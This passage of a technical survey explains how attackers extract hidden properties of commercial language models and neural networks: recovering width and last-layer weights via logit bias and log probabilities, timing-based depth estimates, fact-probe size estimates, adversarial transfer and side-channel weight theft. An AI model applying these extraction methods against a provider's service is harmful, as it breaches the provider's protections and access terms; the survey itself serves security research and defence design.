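The rank equals *h* if W and H both have rank *h*. The attacker therefore needs at least *h* prompts, varied enough to give *h* linearly independent hidden vectors. If every prompt to the tiny model gave a hidden vector like (1, 0), (2, 0) or (3, 0), the attacker would measure a width of 1. They would also measure 1 if the second column of W were a multiple of the first. Carlini and colleagues consider both problems very unlikely in large models.

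### Looking for a sharp drop

Computers round numbers, so the logits fit the pattern only approximately. If rounding changed the third set of logits to (2, 3, 5, 7, −1.01), it would no longer be a combination of the other two, and the rank would be 3.

Singular values solve this problem. They measure how far a set of vectors extends in each of several perpendicular directions, and the number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. The three exact sets of logits have singular values of 9.77, 1.88 and 0. Rounding error changes the last value to 0.0016, which is still over a thousand times smaller than the one before it. Carlini and colleagues therefore find the largest drop, measured as the ratio of one singular value to the next, and count the values before it.

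They first tested this on open models, whose widths are public:

| Model | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Storing LLaMA 7B's weights with only 8 or 4 bits each, as many services do to save memory, made no meaningful difference.

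The attack underestimated GPT-2 Small's width by 11 because the model barely uses some of its dimensions. When the researchers examined the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 queries at ordinary precision, they found only 757 independent directions. At higher precision they found all 768, but the last dozen or so had much smaller singular values than the rest.

The results that are off by one may have a different cause. Many language models apply LayerNorm, a kind of normalisation, just before the last layer. It subtracts the average of the hidden vector from each of its numbers, which removes one dimension. With a width of 2, for example, it leaves only vectors like (1, −1) and (3, −3), which lie on a single line. The researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), attributes the missing dimension in Pythia-1.4B to normalisation. But their paper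 points out that these models usually add a fixed vector after LayerNorm, which should restore the dimension. Adding (1, 0) to the two vectors above gives (2, −1) and (4, −3), which are not multiples of each other.

An attacker can cancel the fixed vector by subtracting the average logits over all prompts from each set of logits. The measured width then falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm, but stays the same if it uses RMSNorm, a common alternative that skips LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean. Carlini and colleagues used this difference to correctly identify the type of normalisation in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA.

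### Recovering logits that the service doesn't return

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens by as much as 100. An attacker could use this logit bias option to push any token into the top five.

A token's log probability is its logit minus a number that depends on all the logits, including any the attacker has raised. Call that number *c*. Suppose the attacker adds a bias *B* to token *i* but not to a reference token *R*, which is the model's top choice. If *z* stands for the original logits and *y* for the log probabilities that the service returns, then

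y_i = z_i + B − c

y_R = z_R − c

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *c*:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

(The equation in Carlini and colleagues' paper has the wrong sign in front of *B*. Finlayson and colleagues' version agrees with the one here.)

Suppose the tiny model's logits are (2, 3, 5, 7, −1) and the service returns log probabilities for only the top two tokens. Token 5 is the least likely, so the service normally leaves it out. If the attacker adds 10 to its logit, the service returns −0.146 for token 5 and −2.146 for token 4, the reference token. The formula gives −2.146 + 0.146 + 10 = 8, which is the difference between their original logits, 7 and −1. The attacker learns only differences between logits, but this is enough, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

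If each query returns five log probabilities, one of them for the reference token, it reveals four logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, getting all the logits for one prompt would take 25,000 queries. But an attacker who wants only the width, *h*, needs the logits of just slightly more than *h* tokens, for slightly more than *h* prompts. For a width of 2,048, that is about 2,048 × 2,048 / 4, or just over a million short queries.

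### The widths of OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

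OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths, and they deleted the data they had collected.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. OpenAI's service didn't always return the same probabilities for the same query, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware, so they first had to separate the copies' answers. To do this, they left the top two tokens unbiased in every query and used the difference between those tokens' log probabilities, which varied slightly from copy to copy.

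They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers traditionally choose powers of two and errors in the data could only make the width look larger. For example, 504 corrupted sets would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

This is plausible, but the reasoning is weaker than the measurement because some widths aren't powers of two, such as babbage-002's 1,536 and GPT-2 XL's 1,600. Carlini and colleagues' confirmed figures can't be used to check it, since they are secret and belong to other versions of the model.

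### The last layer and no further

An attacker can also recover the last layer's weights from the same data, but only up to a change of coordinates. In the tiny model, the true columns of W are (1, 0, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1, −1), but the columns (1, 1, 2, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, −1) fit the data equally well. The hidden vector (2, 1) gives the logits (2, 3, 5, 7, −1) with the second pair, and the hidden vector (2, 3) gives the same logits with the true pair. No query can distinguish the two versions, and Carlini and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in real transformers.

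They extracted this layer from ada and babbage. After they aligned the coordinates, the root mean square difference between the extracted weights and the true ones was less than 0.001. To protect the weights of the other three models, they did not extract the layer from them.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the total. The attack did not recover the other layers, because the rank argument works only if nothing but a matrix multiplication separates the hidden vector from the output. Earlier layers are followed by non-linear steps, after which a combination of inputs no longer gives the same combination of outputs. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) and (−1, 1) into (0, 1). The original vectors add up to (0, 0), but the results add up to (1, 1). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious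 way around this. The attack also doesn't reveal how many layers there are.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues thought of the attack in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its service first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the blog post, both companies limited customers' ability to use logit bias and log probabilities together. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

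A developer in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* reported that OpenAI's logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. They had used a bias of 100 to get log probabilities for a fixed set of tokens, and the change broke their program. Users in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noticed that OpenAI now returned up to 20 log probabilities per token instead of five.

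The change didn't prevent the attack, but it made the attack require more queries. If customers can set the temperature to 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks it. In the tiny model, token 5 overtakes token 4 once its bias exceeds 8, which again gives the difference between their logits. The attacker can find this point by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Carlini and colleagues needed 10 queries per logit with this method and 3.7 with a better version that adjusts many tokens at once, compared with a quarter of a query per logit for the original attack.

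Finlayson and colleagues point out that finding a new set of logits takes fewer queries once somebody has collected *h* independent sets. In the tiny model, anyone who has the first two sets and learns that a new one begins with 2 and 3 can work out that the rest is 5, 7 and −1. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimate that this shortcut would cut the number of queries per prompt from 20,000 to about 800 on a service that returns log probabilities. The first attacker would still have to collect the initial sets without the shortcut, but could share them with everyone else.

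Some newer models don't return log probabilities. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models, but *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they have switched reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* recommended log probabilities for tasks such as classification and autocomplete, but customers have since complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* and *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that several newer models don't provide them. These restrictions may have nothing to do with theft. Limiting a service to one log probability per generated token doesn't fully protect it, because Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) could still estimate the width from those in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*.

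### Other defences and their costs

Removing logit bias would stop both 2024 attacks, but customers have good uses for it. In the forum thread *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a developer moving a company's products from OpenAI to Gemini asked Google for the option. The company had used it to ban certain words and to make the model choose from a fixed set of answers. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still let customers ban words but not make a word slightly more or less likely.

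A service could add noise to the logits, but this makes the answers less useful. The noise would have to be the same each time a customer repeats a prompt, or an attacker could average it away.

Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would keep the attacker from learning enough logits. But an attacker could open many accounts, so the provider would have to track all its customers' prompts together, which raises privacy problems. The provider also couldn't base the limit on the model's width, because anyone who discovered the limit would learn the width.

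An easier option is to fake the width. The owner adds extra columns to W and multiplies them by random numbers, keeping their effect too small to matter to customers but large enough to look real. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 this way. They don't report whether an attacker could find the true width by repeating each prompt and averaging the results, which might work if the random numbers changed with every query.

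The most thorough defence is an architecture whose logits can vary independently. One way to build it is to add a layer wider than the vocabulary, followed by a non-linear step. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the new last layer would need more than 10 billion weights (100,000 × 100,000), which is more than all of LLaMA 7B has. Finlayson and colleagues mention other architectures that avoid the problem and perform well, but the owner would have to train a new model.

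### Detecting changes to a model

Finlayson and colleagues didn't think providers needed to close the leak. They argued that it does little harm, since a competitor can't use a model's width to copy the model or improve their own, and that it helps customers check what they are paying for.

Customers of the tiny model could learn that the third logit always equals the sum of the first two. If the model then produced (2, 3, 6, 7, −1), where the third is not the sum of the first two, they would know that the provider had changed the last layer, probably by retraining the whole model. If a prompt they had used before gave different logits that still fitted the pattern, the provider would more likely have changed the hidden instruction it adds to every prompt, or retrained only other layers.

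The researchers tested the idea on pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The logits from one copy fitted only that copy's pattern, not those of the copies saved just before and after it. The same test could expose a company that sells an open model as its own in breach of the model's licence, although the company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly.

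Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the same fact about logits to reconstruct hidden prompts. This makes the leak look less harmless, because hidden prompts can contain private information. A model's probabilities depend on relatively few numbers, so the method can compress them without loss and use the probabilities from many generated tokens at once. It recovered exact hidden prompts 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, and in one test it raised the success rate from 17% to 60%. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues had dismissed this kind of attack as a known threat that their method would only make more efficient.

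## Estimating the size of a closed language model from restricted access

The cheap 2024 attacks that recover a model's width require logit bias. Without it, people still estimate the size of closed models from what every customer can see: the text, the time it takes to arrive and the price. Some services also return the log probability of each generated token.

### Collecting the same tokens from many prompts

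NightVision, an attack that Ellis and colleagues published in July 2026, needs the log probability of only the generated token. Like the 2024 attacks, it fills a table with values for many tokens under many prompts and estimates the model's width from the table's rank. To fill the table without logit bias, the attacker sends each prompt repeatedly and records every new token returned.

Different prompts produce different tokens, so the table has gaps. Suppose a model has five tokens and the attacker sees these:

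| Prompt | Tokens seen |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 4 |
| D | 3, 5 |

No token appears under all four prompts, but tokens 1, 2 and 4 appear under every prompt except D. NightVision repeatedly drops the prompt or token with the largest share of gaps until no gaps are left. The remaining tokens form the common set, whose size must exceed the model's width.

The attacker therefore wants prompts that almost any token could follow. Ellis and colleagues used strings of five random characters, such as emoji, Braille and Hebrew letters, and set the temperature to 2, the highest that most services allow. After one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens together had 68% of the probability at temperature 1 and only 14% at temperature 2. After a more predictable prompt, the top 100 still had 34% at temperature 2.

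The attack still takes a huge number of queries. If every token were equally likely, the attacker would need roughly V × ln(D) samples per prompt, where V is the vocabulary size and D is the number of prompts. With 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, that is about a million samples per prompt. The researchers used 20,000 prompts and took up to a million samples for each.

NightVision's table is noisier than those of the 2024 attacks, so its singular values shrink gradually instead of dropping sharply. The attacker looks for the sharpest bend in their curve, within the range where the signal fades into rounding noise, and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128.

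For OLMo-3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, this range was 3,585 to 4,730, and the sharpest bend was very close to the true width. Llama-3.1-8B has the same width, but its range was only 1,655 to 3,077, so the estimate had to be too low. The researchers think they had too few samples for that model, in which case the method gives only a lower bound.

NightVision estimated the widths of 32 open models, which ranged from 576 to 4,096. Its estimates were off by 23% on average, but were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. An error of 23% is almost enough to confuse a width of 4,096 with one of 3,072. The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. For some of the other models, the error was between 49% and 64%.

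### From waiting time to depth

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can generate the first token. In each layer, a step called attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The work per comparison grows with the width. For long prompts, Ellis and colleagues therefore use this formula:

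time ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

Here L is the depth (number of layers), ℓ is the prompt length and d is the width. The constants β and α depend on the hardware and software, and the attacker estimates them by timing open models of known depth and width.

Suppose that, after subtracting α, a long prompt takes 2 seconds on an open model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. If the same prompt takes 2.5 seconds on a victim with the same width, the victim has 32 × 2.5/2 = 40 layers. But an attacker can infer only depth multiplied by width from the time, so one who thought the victim's width was 3,072 would calculate 53 layers.

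The attacker then estimates the number of weights by assuming that the victim has the same proportions as Meta's Llama 3 models:

weights ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives the correct total of 8.03 billion weights, but it can fail badly for mixture-of-experts models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 151,936, it gives 3.2 billion weights instead of the actual 30.5 billion. In tests, the researchers used each model's true proportions where they had them on file, but an attacker wouldn't have those for a secret model.

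They report several averages, which cover different models:

| Models | Width used for depth and size | Error in width | Error in depth | Error in number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | Not applicable | 23% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Over 3 billion weights | True width | Not applicable | About 53% | About 53% |
| A selection of larger models | Estimated width | About 40% | About 25% | About 65% |

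The paper gives three different descriptions of the models selected for the last row: ordinary models (not mixture-of-experts) with at least 2 billion weights; models ranging from 4 billion weights to a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model; and ordinary models with at least 3 billion weights plus mixture-of-experts models. Depth estimates were more accurate in this row, even though the attacker had only an estimated width, possibly because the models were different or because errors in width and timing partly cancelled out. For models under 3 billion weights, the errors in depth and size were often over 100%, probably because attention accounts for less of the waiting time.

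### Trying it on a commercial service

Ellis and colleagues ran all these models themselves rather than attacking a commercial service. The median attack used about 4 × 10¹¹ tokens, which would cost about $400,000 at $1 per million. Willison's weblog (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. At that price the attack would cost about $3.2 million, and it would work only if those models returned the log probabilities it needs. The 2024 attackers paid at most $800 to find a model's exact width.

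The number of queries is also a problem. Each one used about 40 tokens, so 4 × 10¹¹ tokens amounts to ten billion queries. At a thousand per second, they would take nearly four months, and the provider would probably notice.

The timing step is far cheaper because it uses only 10 million tokens, which cost $10 at $1 per million. Taking more measurements hardly improves its results. It is harder to determine whether the formula fits commercial models.

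Epoch AI, a research organisation, timed several of them with prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the time to the first token was roughly

time in seconds = 0.65 + 5.5x + 8.0x²

where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. The squared term doesn't overtake the linear term until about 690,000 tokens. For the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, it would do so at about 1.1 million, slightly more than the model accepts. NightVision's formula has no linear term, so it would fit these models poorly at most prompt lengths.

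The formula would fail completely on Claude Sonnet 5, giving a depth of about zero, because the time for that model rose almost in a straight line, with no measurable squared term. The results for Claude Opus 5 were noisier but also consistent with a straight line. Epoch AI concludes that these Claude models probably rely much less on full attention, in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Reaching this conclusion required only timing measurements and an ordinary account.

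Ellis and colleagues had a similar problem with the open Qwen3.5 models, which use full attention in only a quarter of their layers. These models needed a separate value of β, so an attacker would have to know in advance which kind of model they were timing.

Recognising a known model by its timing is easier than estimating the size of an unknown one. Alhazbi and colleagues (2025) identify language models from the gaps between tokens in network traffic, but such methods need earlier recordings of each model they identify.

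A provider can stop NightVision's width estimate by withholding log probabilities. Timing is harder to hide, because an attacker can average away random delays, and making every answer as slow as the slowest would annoy customers.

### Counting obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its text answers alone, by measuring how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. A model has to store a fact such as the year a particular museum was founded, because it can't work it out like the answer to an arithmetic problem. If the museum could have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. Earlier studies estimated that language models store between 2 and 3.6 bits of knowledge per weight, so the year would take up the equivalent of 2.5 to 4.5 weights.

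Nobody can count all the facts in a model, so Li uses a test of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. An easy question asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*. Many of the hardest ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist, along with a paper, colleague or institution as evidence. The model's score is its average over the seven tiers.

In the revised version of July 2026, Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score. To compare two models, an attacker can use

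ratio of sizes = 10^(difference in score / 15.9)

A model that scores 5 points higher than another is therefore about twice as large, according to this formula.

To check accuracy, Li left out one open model at a time, refitted the line to the other 92 and predicted the missing model's size. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so for an estimate of 1 trillion weights, it runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion.

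A few errors were much larger. The method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion weights, seven times too many, and Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion instead of 109 billion. In theory, the number of facts a model stores sets a minimum for its size, but Li's estimates can be too high as well as too low because they come from a line fitted through the middle of the data.

Refusals are a common reason for low estimates, because the test scores "I don't know" as zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in the fifth tier, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. The newer model's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which would imply that it is about 22 times smaller. Li attributes most of the difference to caution. Similarly, the estimates for Claude Opus fell from 892 billion weights for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. A provider that trained its model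 to refuse obscure questions would also hide the model's size.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for the number of weights active for each token. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use.

### How scoring changed the estimates

The first version, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion weights. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers, reran the analysis for the forum LessWrong and got 1.5 trillion after correcting two problems.

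The larger problem was in the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a tier's score could be negative. The paper stated that negative scores would stand, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess a lot. The average score rose from about −0.39 to 0.05 for models under 1 billion weights, but only from 0.51 to 0.57 for models over 500 billion.

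The small models' raised scores made the fitted line flatter, so each extra point corresponded to a larger increase in size. Ten extra points corresponded to 4.8 times as many weights with the raised scores, but only 2.3 times without them. The effect was greatest for the highest-scoring closed models.

Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Benjamin and Lawrence see the change in the estimate as evidence that the method is too sensitive to choices like these, and they don't consider 1.5 trillion a reliable figure for GPT-5.5's size.

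In response, Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li also found that different penalties fit the open models almost equally well but change individual estimates by a factor of two or three, so testing on open models can't settle which scoring is right for closed ones. The estimate for GPT-5.5 also depends on extending the line well beyond the data, because only two of the sizes used for calibration are around 1 trillion weights or more.

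Despite the criticism, Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of model size. They also confirmed that newer open models score no higher on these facts than older ones of the same size. The second finding matters because models have quickly improved at reasoning without growing, which makes most other tests useless for estimating size.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a similar idea but tests how well models have memorized popular texts. The method gives lower bounds on a model's size and can test which of two models is larger.

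### Speed and price

To generate each token, a model's processors must read the weights it uses from memory. If a group of processors can read 20 terabytes per second and the weights in use take up 200 gigabytes, the model can produce at most about 100 tokens per second for each customer, unless it uses a method that generates several tokens at once. A smaller model is faster and usually cheaper to run.

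Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this to estimate the size of GPT-4o. The article, published by Epoch AI, compares these speeds and prices:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 |

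Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 processors could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, assuming each processor costs $3 an hour. The version that best matched GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Assuming GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o has about 200 billion, but warned that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 400 billion.

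These estimates depend on things customers can't see, such as the provider's profit margin and how many requests it processes together. The figure for GPT-4 is also an assumption, and any error in it carries over to the estimate for GPT-4o.

Price is an unreliable guide to size even for open models, whose sizes are public. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares prices across several providers and shows that neither total nor active size fully determines them. Many providers charge close to the developer's own price, and competition may also affect prices. Willison notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same price, each 20% below its predecessor's, but that doesn't mean they are the same size.

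### Two estimates of GPT-4o

Ellis and colleagues don't estimate the size of any closed model, so only the other two methods can be compared on closed models. Li reports scores of 68.6% for GPT-4 and 65.4% for GPT-4o, which correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion weights on the calibration line.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and price (Erdil) | 1.8 trillion (assumed) | 200 billion (100 to 400 billion) |
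| Obscure facts (Li, revised) | 620 billion (190 billion to 2 trillion) | 390 billion (120 billion to 1.2 trillion) |

The two methods give overlapping ranges for GPT-4o's size, so their estimates are consistent, but that is partly because the ranges are so wide. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-4o at 720 billion parameters, well above Erdil's range.

The estimates differ more on how much smaller GPT-4o is than GPT-4. Speed and price suggest that it is eight times smaller, but the difference in test scores suggests only 1.6 times. Both could be roughly right if GPT-4o uses a smaller share of its weights for each token than GPT-4 does, because speed depends mainly on the active weights and knowledge depends more on the total. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters comes from scaling GPT-4 down as a whole, so it would miss any experts that GPT-4o stores but seldom uses.

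## What a stolen architecture lets an attacker do

Researchers often justify studying architecture theft by what an attacker could do with a stolen architecture, such as fool the victim model more reliably or steal its weights. For two of the attacks in earlier sections, researchers also tested how much the stolen architecture helps to fool the victim. Stealing the weights has proved much harder than stealing the architecture, even with perfect measurements.

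### Fooling the victim with altered images

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Somebody with a full copy of the model can calculate which changes to make. One simple method finds how the loss changes with each pixel of an image x, then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

altered image = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss at x)

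An attacker without a copy of the victim model has to train a substitute, design adversarial images on that, and hope that they also fool the victim. This works better when the two networks are similar, so a stolen architecture should help.

Park and colleagues tested this with two networks they had reconstructed by timing instructions inside an enclave. They altered 500 pictures of clothing with this method and counted how many the victim got wrong:

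| Architecture of the substitute | LeNet fooled | VGG-7 fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed from the victim | 57.8% | 83.4% |
| VGG-16 | 32.0% | 46.0% |
| ResNet50 | 4.0% | 39.6% |
| AlexNet | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| MobileNet | 2.0% | 43.4% |
| 50 random networks (average) | 33.9% | 46.3% |

The reconstructed architectures did best even though each had a few settings wrong.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the architecture extracted by DeepSniffer, their attack on a graphics processor's memory traffic, helps an attacker fool the victim model, here a ResNet18. They altered each photograph to fool four substitute models at once, and counted it as a success only if the victim gave the wrong answer that the attacker had chosen. The success rate was 75.9% when the substitutes were four versions of the extracted architecture, 43% with four other ResNets, 25.5% with DenseNets, 18.1% with VGG networks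 and 14.6% with a mixture of types.

### Were the other substitutes good enough?

Neither comparison tested the most obvious guess, the victim's own published design. The four other ResNets tried against ResNet18 had 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, and Park and colleagues didn't try LeNet's published design against LeNet. An attacker who guessed correctly would have had the exact architecture, whereas DeepSniffer's versions had an extra ReLU and some wrong layer sizes.

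Knowing only the architecture family helped a lot. Hu and colleagues also tried random groups of four substitutes on one pair of classes, and every group that succeeded more than 20% of the time included a ResNet. The metamodel of Oh and colleagues usually identified a network's family from its outputs alone, so an attacker might get much of this benefit without a side channel.

An attacker could also train better substitutes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial images transfer better when they are made on networks trained to resist such images, even between convolutional networks and transformers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relationship between a substitute's resistance and how well its images transfer. But it ranked 68 networks that all had some defence, while the first study compared defended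 networks with ordinary ones, so both findings could be right.

According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), using several types of network as substitutes matters more than the exact architecture within each type.

The results also depend on how researchers count successes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that common tests can exaggerate how well adversarial images transfer when the tests allow large changes and accept any wrong answer. Park and colleagues accepted any wrong answer, so the DeepSniffer result is stronger evidence in this respect. Both studies show that a stolen architecture is better than a poorly chosen substitute, but they don't show how much it would help an attacker who chose substitutes well.

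### Guessing weights from power use

An attacker who also had the victim's weights wouldn't need a substitute model. Attackers usually extract weights from physical measurements with correlation power analysis, a method researchers developed to steal cryptographic keys. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts the signal it would produce, and keeps the guess whose prediction best fits the measurements. *CSI NN* uses this method to attack microcontrollers.

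A chip calculates a weighted sum in steps, adding one product at a time to a running total:

new total = old total + weight × input

The new total replaces the old one in the chip's memory, and each bit that flips uses a little power. So for every possible value of the weight, the attacker predicts how many bits would have flipped in each recorded run. After choosing a value, they update the total and move on to the next weight.

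Suppose the attacker is choosing between weights of 2 and 3:

| Old total | Input | Bits flipped if the weight is 2 | Bits flipped if the weight is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 (total becomes 6) | 2 (total becomes 7) |
| 5 | 2 | 2 (total becomes 9) | 3 (total becomes 11) |
| 6 | 3 | 2 (total becomes 12) | 2 (total becomes 15) |

If the second run gives the strongest signal and the other two are equal, the weight is 3. If the first run gives the weakest signal and the other two are equal, the weight is 2.

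In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method against EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, but measured electromagnetic emissions instead of power. They ran the model on two small Nvidia computers of the kind found in cameras and drones. On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. On the Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer, using up to 3 million traces.

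The attack on the Orin stopped after one layer because the device's software stores weights as 8-bit numbers and adds four products in a single step. In deeper layers, an attacker would have to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations.

Recording the traces on the Nano took ten days, and each weight then took about six minutes to calculate. At that rate, a million weights would take over 11 years on one processor, although many processors could share the work. The researchers thought a well-funded company or state could extract a whole model. They also expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first two. But they attacked a network with random weights, which can behave quite differently from a trained one.

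### Why deeper layers need more traces

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers, contradicts this expectation. The team tried to recover every layer of trained networks. Earlier work had often assumed that the attacker knew the preceding weights, including Horvath and colleagues' *Kraken*, which searched for a language model's weights in radio emissions. The new study did not assume this, so a mistake in one weight could affect all the later ones.

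The researchers simulated the measurements and at first gave the attacker the exact number of flipped bits at every step, with no noise. Under these conditions, it takes fewer than ten traces to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method. Neural networks took far more:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces needed to match the original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
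| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces the attack needed grew roughly exponentially with a layer's depth, while the number of weights made little difference. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The attack on ResNet-18 failed at the second-to-last layer, after about 2,400 hours of graphics processor time that would have cost over $5,000 to rent.

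Weights in deeper layers are harder to tell apart partly because the numbers inside a classifier vary less there. An attacker can distinguish two weights only if the inputs make them produce different signals, but a classifier gradually discards the details of a picture until only the class is left. ReLU also turns many of the numbers into zeros, and any weight multiplied by zero gives zero. Encryption, by contrast, scrambles its data thoroughly, so the numbers keep varying.

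Qaiss and colleagues partly compensated for this by using realistic images, which kept more variety in the deeper layers than random inputs did. Because a convolutional filter uses the same weights across the whole image, they could also measure each weight at the position where its inputs varied most. Without this step, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

The other reason is rounding. A chip might, for example, keep only three significant digits. If the input is 3 and the running total is zero, weights of 0.101 and 0.102 give totals of 0.303 and 0.306, which an attacker can distinguish. If the running total is already 512, it stays at 512 with either weight.

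Real chips keep more digits, but running totals tend to grow and some filters have thousands of weights. For the second weight in a filter, a neighbouring value gave the same total for about half the inputs, and for later weights this happened for nearly all inputs. Even 150,000 noiseless traces weren't enough to recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly.

### Adding realistic noise

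These networks use 16-bit numbers, so a step can flip at most 16 bits. When Qaiss and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits, making an accurate copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With 8 bits of noise it took about 400,000, and with 16 bits even 800,000 weren't enough.

To estimate the noise in real measurements, they adjusted the noise in their simulation until it reproduced the *BarraCUDA* results, which required a standard deviation of about 850 bits. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 at this noise level with 12.24 million traces. The attack got only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer exactly right, and 1.74% in the second.

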